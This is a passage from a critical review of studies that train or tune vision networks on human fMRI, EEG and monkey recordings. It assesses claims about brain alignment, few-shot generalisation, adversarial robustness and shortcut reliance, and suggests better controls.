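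Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems. They use DIR, their main tests involve no image generator, and their decoding test requires identifying the right picture out of 50. A decoder that could tell only which of eight equally large groups the picture belonged to would be right about 16% of the time.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a point about decoding that also applies to training encoders. A reconstruction will look realistic whether or not it reflects brain activity, so realism doesn't help to decide whether it does. Identification among 100 candidates is a much better test, because a genuine reconstruction succeeds about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%. Similarly, a gain over the original CLIP is likely whether the encoder learned from the brain data or from the labels, so it does little to distinguish the two. A gain over a label-only control would be much more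 informative.

### What "unseen" means

The backbones' pre-training data probably included the 50 "unseen" categories. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such exposure matters a great deal. For each of 12 broad concepts, such as animals, the researchers removed every picture containing it from one person's training data, then used object detectors to check whether the decoded pictures contained the right objects. MindEye2, a recent decoder, reproduced 44% of the objects when that person's training data included the concept but only 10% when it didn't, even though the decoder had also trained on other people's responses to the concept. A standard CLIP-based score fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%.

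Predicting brain responses from pictures was much easier than the reverse. A model trained without the concept kept 87% of its score. Kim and colleagues traced this mainly to its pre-trained backbone, DINOv2. A different pre-trained backbone worked about as well, and one with random weights gave almost no benefit. Their explanation is that the pre-trained backbone can already represent pictures of a new concept, so the model needs only a simple mapping from that representation to the voxels.

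The image encoder in brain-in-the-loop supervision also starts from a pre-trained backbone. If training helps with the 150 categories by, for example, reducing the influence of backgrounds, it should also help with the 50 test categories, such as ducks and camels, whatever the source of the training signal. Success on the test categories is therefore good evidence that the encoder did more than memorise, but little evidence of whether the change came from the brain data.

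The test is also easier when the training categories include close relatives of the test categories. The supplement lists the 50 test categories but not the 150 training ones, so readers can't judge from the paper how much a swan or a llama differed from what was in the training set. Chen and colleagues could plot each test category's gain against its distance from the nearest training category. A stricter test would follow Kim and colleagues and leave all birds, or all animals, out of the training set.

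### Correlations and P values

GW distance and one-shot accuracy both change steadily during training, so the nearly linear relation between them is weak evidence that better alignment with the brain leads to better classification, though Chen and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of this. Accuracy would correlate just as strongly with the total electricity used for training. Points from one training run are also not independent, so a P value that treats them as separate models will be far too small.

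Separate training runs with different weights on the brain terms would be more convincing. Federer and colleagues did this, with ten random starting points for each weight. Accuracy was highest when the brain term was a tenth as large as the classification term, and fell as its weight increased further.

The tiny P values for the main comparisons depend partly on how many times the team repeated each test. Most comparisons used 50 or 100 repeats, but the one for out-of-distribution tasks used 3,100 (100 for each of 31 tasks). For the same average gain and spread, quadrupling the number of repeats doubles the t statistic and lowers the P value, even if the team scans no more people and trains no more encoders.

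A fairer calculation treats each person as one data point. CLIP-base's average one-shot gain was 10.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.47 across the three people. That gives a t statistic of about 38 with two degrees of freedom and a P value of about 0.0007. The published P values for the same average gain are between 10⁻⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹²⁴.

So the gain remains under the fairer calculation, but that calculation only tests whether the training helped. Three label-only runs might have agreed just as closely. To test whether the brain data contributed, one would compare real and shuffled responses for each person and check whether the difference was consistent. Three people would be a small sample for that. Kamitani's design is a better model because he made all the main choices of method using one person's scans, then tested them on four others.

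### The best case for the brain signal

The loss does not refer to WordNet or to broad groups, yet the embeddings of the test categories came to match both more closely. Training on flat labels might be expected to do the opposite, because an encoder that followed the labels to the extreme would place all 150 categories equally far apart and erase any hierarchy among them. The brain data could counteract this through the neighbourhood and GW terms.

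The pattern also appeared with each of the three people's scans and, to varying degrees, with most of the eight backbones, so neither one unusual brain nor a peculiarity of CLIP explains it well. In related work, brain data can also pass strict controls. When Kim and colleagues trained decoders on artificial brain responses to a missing concept, correctly paired responses recovered 64% of the lost object recall for one person, while wrongly paired ones recovered 12%.

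These are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but they don't show how much the labels contributed. A small perceptron trained on top of a fixed backbone may stop far short of making all categories equally distant. Up to that point, labels could sharpen the broad groups by reducing the influence of pose and background. If training on labels alone weakened the groups, most of the sharpening would be due to the brain data. Chen and colleagues could test this without new scans by replacing each brain response with a learned vector for its category and training the same perceptron on the same photographs.

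## Tuning a network to one brain region at a time

Chen and colleagues paired photographs with brain responses by category label, so the labels alone might explain their results. Mulrooney and Brockmeier (2024), at the University of Delaware, avoided this problem in *Contrastive Learning to Fine-tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* by pairing each photograph with the response it had produced. They tuned AlexNet to one region of one person's brain at a time. AlexNet had already learned from ImageNet labels, but the tuning used no labels, so labels cannot have caused the changes that tuning made. Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier (2026) published a revised version of the paper under the same title in *PLOS Computational Biology*.

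### Matching a photograph to its own response

The team used recordings from all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and averaged each response over the showings of a photograph. They sorted the brain regions into an early group (V1 to V4) and a higher group (regions that respond to bodies, faces, places or words). They tuned a separate copy of AlexNet for every region, hemisphere and person, producing 280 networks in all.

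During tuning, AlexNet turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers. One linear map converts these numbers, and another converts the voxel responses, into vectors of the same length. A small network then processes both vectors. For a region of 500 voxels, the vectors have 400 numbers before this network and 100 after it. The loss for photograph i is

−log [ exp(s(image i, response i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(image i, response j)/τ) ]

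where s is cosine similarity, τ is 0.3, and j runs over the other 1,023 responses in the batch. CLIP's loss also includes the correct pair in the sum. Leaving it out means the loss can fall below zero.

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own response and of 0.3, 0 and 0 to three others (invented numbers). The loss is 0.55. If tuning raises the photograph's similarity to its own response to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to −0.45. The gradient passes back through every layer of AlexNet, so tuning changes how the network processes pixels. Brain-in-the-loop supervision probably doesn't change this.

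To score a tuned network, the team discarded the added parts and reduced the activity of one AlexNet layer to 1,000 principal components. They used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from these components. The score is the average correlation between the predicted and measured responses to held-out photographs.

They put two baselines through the same steps, an untuned AlexNet and an AlexNet tuned by regression to predict voxel responses.

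### Why the journal version reports larger gains

| | Preprint, early areas | Preprint, higher areas | Journal, early areas | Journal, higher areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.354 |
| Contrastive tuning | 0.434 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.364 |
| Regression tuning | 0.424 | 0.359 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| Voxels that contrastive tuning predicted better than no tuning | 75.5% | 50.7% | 92.9% | 77.6% |

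In the preprint, contrastive tuning helped a little in early areas and not at all in higher ones. Mulrooney and Brockmeier suggested that the photographs might contain too few faces and words for the network to learn a specialised region's preferences, or that AlexNet's features were already good enough. In the journal version, the gain was significant in both sets of areas, though more than twice as large in early ones.

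The reported tuning settings are the same in both versions, but the scoring mostly changed. For the preprint, the team chose the best layer for each region using untuned AlexNet and then used that layer for the tuned networks too. But tuning moved the best layer, usually one or two layers later after contrastive tuning and nearly always to the last or second-to-last layer after regression tuning. The preprint's scores were therefore probably too low for both methods, especially regression. Mulrooney and Brockmeier had blamed overfitting for regression's poor score, but once every network could use its own best layer, regression scored slightly higher than contrastive tuning, though the difference was not significant.

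The team also changed which photographs they used to fit the ridge regression. The preprint used the same photographs that had tuned the network. A tuned network may match the responses to those photographs unusually well, including their noise, and a regression fitted to them can then do badly on new ones. The journal version avoided this problem by using only photographs held back from tuning. That left about 1,050 to 1,180 photographs for fitting 1,000 features, which is probably why the untuned score fell from 0.430 to 0.386. Features that already suit the region help more when data are this scarce, so some of the larger gain may come from the shortage of photographs and would shrink with more of them.

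The gain in higher areas is also uneven across people. Three of the eight gained about 0.02 each and account for nearly three quarters of the total, while the other five gained between 0.003 and 0.007 each.

The effect sizes in the two versions are not comparable. For early areas, the effect size fell from 1.65 to 0.465 even though the gain grew about sixfold. Reproducing 1.65 from the published scores requires dividing the average gain by the spread of the gains, while reproducing 0.465 requires dividing it by the spread of people's scores.

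### Other people and other regions

For the preprint, Mulrooney and Brockmeier took networks tuned on one person and fitted new regressions from their features to another person's voxels. In early areas, five of the eight people did better with somebody else's network than with their own. For the seventh person, networks tuned on the second person improved on untuned AlexNet in 80% of voxels, compared with 75% for networks tuned on the seventh person's own responses. The networks that transferred best came from the two people with the cleanest recordings, so less noise seems to have mattered more than tuning to the individual. In higher areas, networks tuned on another person rarely beat untuned AlexNet.

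Tuning one network per region on everyone's responses gave a similar result. In the journal version, this pooling raised the score for early areas from 0.409 to 0.428, but the score for higher areas only from 0.364 to 0.368, which was not significant. The difference fits earlier evidence that higher areas vary more between people. Each person had seen mostly different photographs, so pooling also adds photographs, and the gain in early areas does not come only from what the eight brains share.

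The strongest test of transfer used nine people from the Natural Object Dataset, which another group had recorded with a 3-tesla scanner. Each person had seen 4,000 ImageNet pictures once. With new regressions, the pooled networks raised the average correlation in V1 to V4 from 0.142 to 0.153. The correlation rose for all nine people, by between 1% and 18%. This makes it unlikely that tuning had merely adapted AlexNet to the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. If it had, untuned AlexNet should have done better here, because it had trained on ImageNet. The test covered only early areas and the 50 most reliable voxels in each region.

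Neither version includes a shuffled-brain control, but comparing regions partly substitutes for one. For a given person, every network started from the same AlexNet and was trained on the same photographs. Differences between a network tuned to the PPA and one tuned to V1 must therefore come from the recordings, or from incidental features of a region such as its noise and number of voxels.

Mulrooney and colleagues compared the networks' RDMs for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For most regions, networks tuned to the same region in different people had more similar RDMs than networks tuned to different regions. The pattern was clearest for the EBA and the place-selective regions, and not significant for the dorsal part of V1. This is good evidence that region-specific information entered the networks. The team also expects networks to transfer between similar regions, but did not test this, for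 example by measuring how well a network tuned to the FFA predicts the EBA.

### Better prediction, worse recognition

A higher correlation with a region's voxels is weak evidence that a network extracts different information from a picture. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it underuses features that are weakly represented in the embedding. Strengthening such a feature can raise the correlation even if the embedding contains no new information.

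A hypothetical voxel responds equally to vertical edges and to greenness, which vary independently and by the same amount. An embedding represents both, but greenness at a tenth of the strength of edges. With 1,000 photographs and a penalty λ of 100, the regression recovers 91% of the contribution of edges but only 9% of the contribution of greenness, and its predictions correlate at 0.77 with the noise-free response. If tuning makes greenness ten times stronger in the embedding, the correlation rises to 1.00, even though the original embedding already contained the same information.

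The same voxels define the training target and the score, so successful tuning should raise the score. Object recognition is a more demanding test because the tuning loss does not reward it. Strengthening a feature can help a classifier, but only if the feature helps tell objects apart.

Mulrooney and colleagues trained new classifiers on the features of every network, using three sets of labelled pictures. The table gives the best result among the contrastively tuned networks for individual people.

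| Test | Untuned AlexNet | Best tuned network | Region of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 45.8% | 43.6% | EBA |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 70.3% | 68.2% | EBA |
| Places365 (scenes) | 29.1% | 27.2% | PPA and the occipital place area |

Every tuned network was worse than untuned AlexNet on all three tests. Performance dropped more for networks tuned to early areas than for those tuned to higher ones, and much more after regression tuning. Among the contrastively tuned networks, the pooled ones for early areas predicted brain responses best and recognised pictures worst. Tuning to place-selective regions did the least damage on scenes, which makes sense, but picking the best of so many networks makes a lucky result more likely.

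One reason for the losses in early areas may be that each hemisphere handles one half of the visual field. V1 in the left hemisphere responds to the right side of a picture when people look at its centre, as they did in the scanner. A network can therefore predict left V1 better by giving less weight to the left side of every photograph, which makes it worse at recognising objects there. Consistent with this, the networks for early areas separated into left and right groups in the comparison of the classifiers' answers.

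In the preprint, Mulrooney and Brockmeier examined this directly by flipping two photographs of a dog beside a person from left to right and classifying them using networks tuned to part of V2. With the right-hemisphere network, the classifier gave "dog" a higher probability when the dog was on the left, in both photographs. With the left-hemisphere network, the opposite happened in one of them. Two photographs are very little data, but this kind of evidence is more informative than a correlation with voxels because it links a known property of the brain region to a change in what the network recognises, on a task that involved no brain data.

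For the journal version, the team instead used tuned embeddings to prompt Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Starting from a single picture, networks tuned to the EBA led to close-ups of people with visible faces, while those tuned to V1 led mostly to people on motorcycles or bicycles or playing sport, without clear faces. This difference held for all eight participants. However, the generator also adds a lot that isn't in the embeddings. When the team generated pictures from 1,000 originals and embedded them again, the correct original ranked between about 30th and 123rd on average as a match, depending on the region, compared with about 12th for CLIP's embeddings.

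### Networks that learn only from brain responses

A network tuned from AlexNet gets most of its abilities from ImageNet, so training from random weights shows more directly what a network can learn from fMRI responses. Allen and colleagues had done this with GNet for V1 to V4. Khosla and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Ventral Visual Stream with Response-Optimized Neural Encoding Models*, extended the approach to two regions further along the visual pathway.

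Each region had its own network, trained on responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each network used one set of convolutional layers for all four people and a separate linear map for each person from those layers to the voxels. The networks were trained only to predict voxel responses and received no category labels at any stage.

To test what the networks had learned, the team treated the predicted voxel responses to new pictures as an embedding and fitted linear classifiers for 16 kinds of object. Accuracy rose from the early regions to the later ones, so the fMRI signal can teach a network something about object categories. Encoding models built on networks pre-trained for object recognition did much better on the same test, which is unsurprising because those networks had been trained on ImageNet categories.

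The classifiers then had to classify pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Encoding models built on AlexNet mostly followed the texture. Khosla and colleagues also compared a network trained on object labels for COCO photographs, and concluded from these comparisons that this part of the visual pathway processes images based on shape. If that is right, training on brain responses can lead a network to a different solution than training on ImageNet labels, even if the resulting network is less accurate overall.

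In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe also started from random weights, this time to study higher visual areas. Single units in their trained networks came to detect faces or words. This shows that the recordings contain information about these categories, but a network trained to predict voxels in a face-selective region almost has to develop a face detector. A result described in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a review of the field, is more telling. Networks trained to predict higher visual areas could also classify pictures and judge the similarity of objects in ways that agreed with people, although they were not trained to do either.

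### Teaching CORnet to generate brain patterns

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, used the whole visual cortex at once. CORnet is a network with four main stages, named after V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and it passes signals through most of them more than once. Since nobody knows exactly which stage corresponds to which brain region, Lu and Wang connected all four to a module that generates a person's fMRI response. They adapted the design from ReAlnet (*Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment*, 2024), a version of CORnet trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp.

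The fMRI version trained on the 1,200 DIR pictures, with a separate network for each of the three people. Lu and Wang averaged the five responses to each picture and compressed the voxels into 1,024 numbers. The loss is

L = classification loss + β × generation loss

The generation loss combines squared error with two rank correlations. It falls when a generated response correlates with the real response to the same picture, and rises when the generated response correlates with responses to other pictures. Many of the pictures don't belong to any of CORnet's 1,000 categories, so Lu and Wang used the original CORnet's outputs as the correct labels. They set β to 40 for the main results.

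A control network, trained with β = 0, had the same pictures and labels but no brain loss. The 50 test pictures came from categories left out of this training. On these pictures, the brain-trained networks' RDMs matched the same person's brain better than the RDMs of the original CORnet or the control did. The average improvement was above 10%, and the largest was 43%.

Both comparisons matter because the extra training itself did some harm. When Lu and Wang tested the networks on the five people in GOD, the brain-trained networks scored higher than the control in the LOC but lower than the original CORnet, so the brain data had apparently limited the damage there without producing a net gain. Lu and Wang suggest that the larger number of voxels in early areas may have biased the training towards simple features. Pictures of plain shapes and letters gave a similar result, with reliable gains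 in V1 to V3 but mixed results in V4 and the LOC.

The networks also matched EEG recordings from ten other people better than the original CORnet or the control did. This test used 200 new pictures, and a network could not do well on it merely by fitting quirks of fMRI or of one person. The advantage was greatest in CORnet's later stages, the reverse of the fMRI pattern. EEG may pick up categories more easily than fine visual detail, which would explain some of the difference.

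The gains did not extend to recognition accuracy on ImageNet, which fell below the original CORnet's and was about the same as the control's. Lu and Wang attribute the fall to the missing labels. The brain-trained networks beat the control on two tests of how closely a network's recognition behaviour resembles people's, but at this setting of β they did not differ significantly from the original.

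Lu and Wang then examined which properties of objects the networks represented, using 49 dimensions that other researchers had derived from people's similarity judgements. Compared with the original CORnet, the last stage of the brain-trained networks represented food, hard artificial objects and electronics more strongly, and animals less strongly. Lu and Wang take this to mean that the brain holds more information about food and artificial objects than a network learns from ImageNet. But they compared the brain-trained networks only with the original CORnet, so retraining on 1,200 pictures with borrowed labels could have produced some of the shift. Running the same analysis on the β = 0 control would show how much.

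## Robustness to perturbed images and misleading objects

Networks tuned on brain responses by Mulrooney and colleagues and by Lu and Wang became worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Brain-aligned training might still help with pictures that mislead a network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture's pixels, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. People can barely see the change, but it can cut the network's accuracy to chance.

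### Classifying pictures while predicting a brain region

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to name the object in a photograph and also predict how one region of a person's brain would respond to the photograph. People recognise objects despite changes in position, size and viewpoint, and this tolerance seems to build up along the visual pathway. If so, training on later regions should make a network more robust than training on early ones.

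The brain data came from the person in the Natural Scenes Dataset with the highest noise ceiling. That dataset has no responses to the ImageNet photographs that the classifier needed, so the team first trained a separate network for each region to predict responses, using 8,859 photographs and the measured responses to them. They froze these predictors and used their outputs in place of scans. For N photographs, the combined loss is

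(1/N) Σ [ ℓ(class output, label) + α ‖response output − predicted response‖² ]

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and α sets how much the brain term counts. Both outputs use the same backbone, so both terms change it. The team removed the response output after training and attacked only the classifier.

The researchers trained one network for each of seven regions. Three of these, V1, V2 and V4, come first in the pathway. The lateral-occipital region (LO) overlaps with the rear of the LOC, and the posterior parahippocampal cortex (PHC) overlaps with the PPA. The other two are the ventral-occipital region (VO), just in front of V4, and the temporal-occipital region (TO), in front of LO.

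The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). For a picture x with label y, it looks for the change τ that maximises

ℓ(f(x + τ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The attack changes the image in small steps that raise the network's loss, and after each step it limits the total change to any pixel to at most ε. With ε = 0.015, or just under 4 of the 255 brightness levels, it made a network trained without brain data label a llama as a "Komodo lizard" with 99.63% confidence. The team also used a one-step attack (FGSM), AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and two attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel (FGM and DeepFool).

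There were four control networks:

| Control | Target for the second output |
|---|---|
| None | No second output |
| Random | Output of a predictor with random, untrained weights |
| V1-shuffle | Predicted V1 response to a different photograph |
| TO-shuffle | Predicted TO response to a different photograph |

The controls were about equally vulnerable to PGD attacks, and all seven brain-guided networks resisted them better. Guidance from V1 and V2 gave similar protection, V4 gave more, LO, VO and PHC gave still more, and TO gave the most. The order was consistent across the other attacks. It also appeared, with smaller gains, on CIFAR-100's small images, and when the team reused the frozen backbones to write captions.

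Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean pictures. This ratio can make a weak classifier look more robust. A network that falls from 60% to 36% keeps a larger share of its accuracy than one that falls from 80% to 44%, although it gets fewer pictures right. But *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports plain accuracy under attack, with five training runs per network, and later regions still gave more protection.

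Recording quality also differed between regions. The average noise ceiling was 43% in TO but only 29–32% in the other six, so TO's lead may come from cleaner data. Noise does not explain the rest of the order as easily, because LO gave more protection than V1 despite a slightly lower ceiling (29.3% against 31.1%). When the team repeated the experiment with three other people's scans, the exact order varied, but later regions still did better than the earliest ones.

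### What changed inside the networks

Small changes to a picture do less damage if the loss changes slowly around it. Shao and colleagues measured this by searching near each photograph for the point where the loss was steepest:

steepness = max ‖gradient of the loss at x′‖, over all pictures x′ within ε of x

The brain-guided networks had gentler slopes than the controls at every distance tested. Networks guided by later brain regions had gentler slopes than those guided by earlier ones, except that the slopes for V2 were slightly steeper than those for V1.

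Simpler methods can also make networks smoother, so the team trained five more with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. These covered a similar range of smoothness but differed from the brain-guided networks in other ways. One test, like that of Khosla and colleagues, used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. Networks guided by later brain regions were more likely to classify these pictures by shape, and weight decay produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

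The RDMs of the weight-decay networks also stayed close to those of the None and shuffled controls, while those of the brain-guided networks moved away. The RDMs of the Random control moved away too, but that control gained no robustness, so a different geometry is not enough by itself to make a network robust.

The team also tested the other networks on perturbations calculated for the None network. At similar levels of smoothness, these perturbations fooled the brain-guided networks less often than the weight-decay ones. Some of this difference is expected, because an attack on one network should work better on others that resemble it. The result therefore supports the claim that brain guidance led to a different solution more strongly than the claim that this solution is harder to attack directly.

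Shao and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025 under the title *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* and added an explanation based on category manifolds. A category manifold is the set of points that pictures of one category occupy in a brain region's or network's representation. Along the human visual pathway, these manifolds become smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary. The brain-guided networks acquired both properties, which predicted how much robustness they gained.

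The team then tried "manifold guidance", which Shao, Zhou and Beck described in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session as aligning whole category manifolds without requiring the network to match the response to each picture. The method qualitatively reproduced the advantage of later regions, which suggests that much of the useful information is about categories. That makes it harder to separate from the information in labels, because ordinary classifier training also produces compact, well-separated categories. A useful control would set the size and separation of the categories by hand, without brain data.

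In the same session, Conwell and Bonner reported comparing more than 1,200 networks with the Natural Scenes Dataset. Of 21 measures of manifold geometry, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted particularly well how closely a network matched higher visual cortex. Earlier work had linked this ratio to learning from few examples. Brain alignment and few-shot accuracy may therefore tend to go together even in networks never trained on brain data. This is another reason not to treat the correlation between them in Chen and colleagues' results as causal.

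### Testing an explanation based on coarse and fine detail

Low spatial frequencies in an image carry broad shapes, and high ones carry fine texture. Brain guidance might work by making a network rely less on fine texture, which small perturbations easily disturb. Another possible explanation involves the "human channel", a middle band of 28–56 cycles per image that other researchers found critical for human object recognition.

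Shao and colleagues tested both ideas in 2026. An attack that can change an image only slightly works best when it changes the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive, so the frequencies in successful perturbations indicate which ones the network relies on. The team compared this reliance with the gain in robustness across seven brain-guided networks and three controls.

| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation between reliance and robustness gain |
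|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Despite the correlation of 0.98, training new networks to rely on the human channel made them less robust, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. To create the bias, the researchers scrambled the phase of all frequencies outside this channel in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. This preserves the strength of each frequency but destroys the shapes it forms. Training networks to rely on both the human channel and very low frequencies also reduced robustness.

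On its own, a bias towards low frequencies improved robustness only slightly, if at all. For a fair comparison with the brain-guided networks, the team trained two low-frequency networks using the same recipe as the 2024 study. One shifted towards low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-guided networks did but was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by LO.

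*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, reported no gain from any frequency bias in an experiment that used filters and added noise. The full paper also found no gain from filtering. Its modest gains came from phase scrambling, which changes a network's reliance on particular frequencies more precisely.

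The RDMs of the frequency-biased networks were also hardly closer to those of V1, V4 or TO than the RDMs of ordinary networks were. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of brain guidance rather than the main cause of its benefits. They suspect that the cause is the geometry of the categories, but they have not yet tested that explanation as strictly as the frequency explanation.

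### Monkey neurons and human EEG

Studies on animals came before those on humans. Li and colleagues used mouse V1 responses in 2019, and Safarani and colleagues used monkey V1 responses in 2021 to make a network more robust to 14 kinds of image distortion. In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues used responses from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual region that responds to objects. They reported greater adversarial robustness and a closer match to human behaviour.

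Dapello and colleagues trained their networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a way of comparing geometry that needs no map from network features to individual neurons. Let K and L be tables of the similarities between pictures in the network and in the brain, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 when the two tables are the same apart from scale. Electrodes in the brain record neurons far more directly than fMRI does, but these recordings are expensive and usually cover fewer pictures.

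Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, turned to human EEG, which is cheap to record. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs from THINGS, four times each. The team trained ResNet-50 to name the object and predict the signal at 17 electrodes over 100 time points. They combined the EEG loss L₁ and the classification loss L₂ as follows:

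L₁/(2δ₁²) + L₂/(2δ₂²) + log δ₁ + log δ₂

Training also adjusts δ₁ and δ₂. For a fixed L₁, the best δ₁² equals L₁, so each loss gets a weight inversely proportional to its size and neither dominates.

The experiment produced 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 designs, ten people and three random starting points. Networks that predicted EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack. The correlation was strongest for the signal 90–140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Signals from electrodes over the earliest visual areas were the easiest to predict, but prediction at electrodes further forward correlated more strongly with robustness. This agrees with the advantage of later regions in the fMRI experiment, although EEG locates activity much less precisely than fMRI.

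The correlation between prediction and robustness may partly reflect differences in network design rather than an effect of one on the other. The designs differed in which layers fed the EEG output, and those that combined the last two blocks of layers generally did well on both measures.

Guo and colleagues describe their gains as modest and short of the state of the art. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a network trains on perturbed pictures. Swin-L, a large network trained this way, correctly classifies 79.7% of clean ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255.

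### Would any noisy target do?

A second training target could make a network more robust even if the target contained no information about vision. If the network has to predict a brain response that belongs to a random other picture, it minimises its squared error by outputting the average response every time. Once it does this, the mismatched targets mostly add random changes to the backbone's weights. Like other forms of added noise, these changes can favour solutions that tolerate small disturbances.

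The EEG results partly support this explanation. Guo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled EEG and on two kinds of random numbers, and all three gave some protection, though less than real EEG. But they show this comparison for the design that had gained most from real EEG, which favors real EEG. Comparing average gains across all 24 designs would be fairer.

In the fMRI experiment, the shuffled and random targets gave little or no protection. The two experiments used different networks, loss weights and brain signals, so it is hard to tell why their controls behaved differently. Noise alone is a poor explanation for the fMRI gains, because training with LO recordings protected a network more than training with V1 recordings that were about equally noisy, and brain guidance produced a stronger preference for shape than weight decay did.

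However, the fMRI controls probably lack a target that is both learnable from the picture and informative about objects. Shuffling the responses removes whatever is specific to the brain, but also makes the target impossible to learn from the picture. The Random control is learnable in principle, because an untrained predictor always gives the same output for the same picture. But that output probably reflects simple properties such as brightness and contrast, and contains little information about objects.

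Word vectors would be a better control because they are both learnable and meaningful. The team could train predictors to output word vectors for the captions of the same 8,859 photographs, then use those outputs to guide new classifiers. If these classifiers were clearly less robust than the one guided by TO, there would be a much stronger case that the robustness comes from something specific to brain responses.

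### Recognising a kitchen without the food

A network can also rely too much on objects that usually appear in a scene. If most kitchens in its training pictures contain food, it may learn to label a scene "kitchen" whenever it detects food and make little use of the room's layout. Lin, Lee and Kuo (2026) tested whether fMRI responses could reduce this reliance in *Play the (Mis)Match*.

The study used fMRI recordings from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and pictures of bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms and kitchens. Its diagnostic set separates pictures that contain the objects that usually identify the room (MATCH) from pictures that lack them (MISMATCH). A network that relies on food to recognize kitchens should do well on the MATCH kitchens and worse on the MISMATCH ones.

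Lin and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and added a squared-error loss that pulled intermediate features towards voxel patterns known to be less sensitive to the telltale objects. This narrowed ResNet's accuracy gap between MATCH and MISMATCH pictures by 24%. Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence an answer, also shifted from single objects to the wider scene. The researchers link this particularly to activity in three scene-selective regions: the PPA, the retrosplenial cortex and the occipital place area.

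The 24% reduction in the gap between MATCH and MISMATCH accuracy does not by itself show that the network improved. If a network scored 90% on MATCH pictures and 70% on MISMATCH pictures (invented numbers), a 24% reduction would shrink the gap from 20 points to 15.2. That could happen because MISMATCH accuracy rose to 74.8%, which would be an improvement, or because MATCH accuracy fell to 85.2%, which would make the network worse. The ideal gap is also probably not zero, since people too may find a kitchen harder to recognise without its usual contents.

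Removing food also tests only whether a network can recognise a kitchen without it, not whether a bowl of fruit in a bedroom would make the network answer "kitchen". Pictures with objects in the wrong room would test that directly.

Lin and colleagues call the work a "proof-of-concept exploration", which fits the evidence. They did not have to label the misleading objects for training, an advantage over methods that require researchers to identify each shortcut in advance. But they chose voxels that respond less to those objects, which builds some of that knowledge into the target. A shuffled-brain control with the same voxels would help here too.

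### Robust networks that categorise unlike people

Across existing networks, matching the brain better is only weakly related to being harder to fool, although the two should generally go together if brain-like representations make networks robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare models with brain recordings and human behaviour. It measured robustness with AutoAttack, using small perturbations of at most 1/255.

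Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. Average agreement with human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest attack and no significant share at the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure responses to texture or a preference for shape over texture. This fits the shape preference in Shao and colleagues' networks, but with 106 benchmarks, some will correlate highly with robustness by chance.

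Hoak and colleagues compared already trained models that differed in architecture, training data and many other ways. Their result is good evidence that a high brain alignment score doesn't guarantee robustness. It is weaker evidence against brain-aligned training, because the models' other differences could also have affected their robustness. Shao and colleagues tested such training more directly by changing the brain target while keeping the network and the classification task the same.

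Hoak and colleagues also left out seven models with a built-in simulation of V1 because AutoAttack did not run on them. They suspect that these models had seemed robust in earlier work only because the attack relied on misleading gradients. Such gradients are less of a concern for the fMRI-guided networks, which kept their advantage under AutoAttack, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

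Robustness does not guarantee human-like judgement either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers made robust by adversarial training. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

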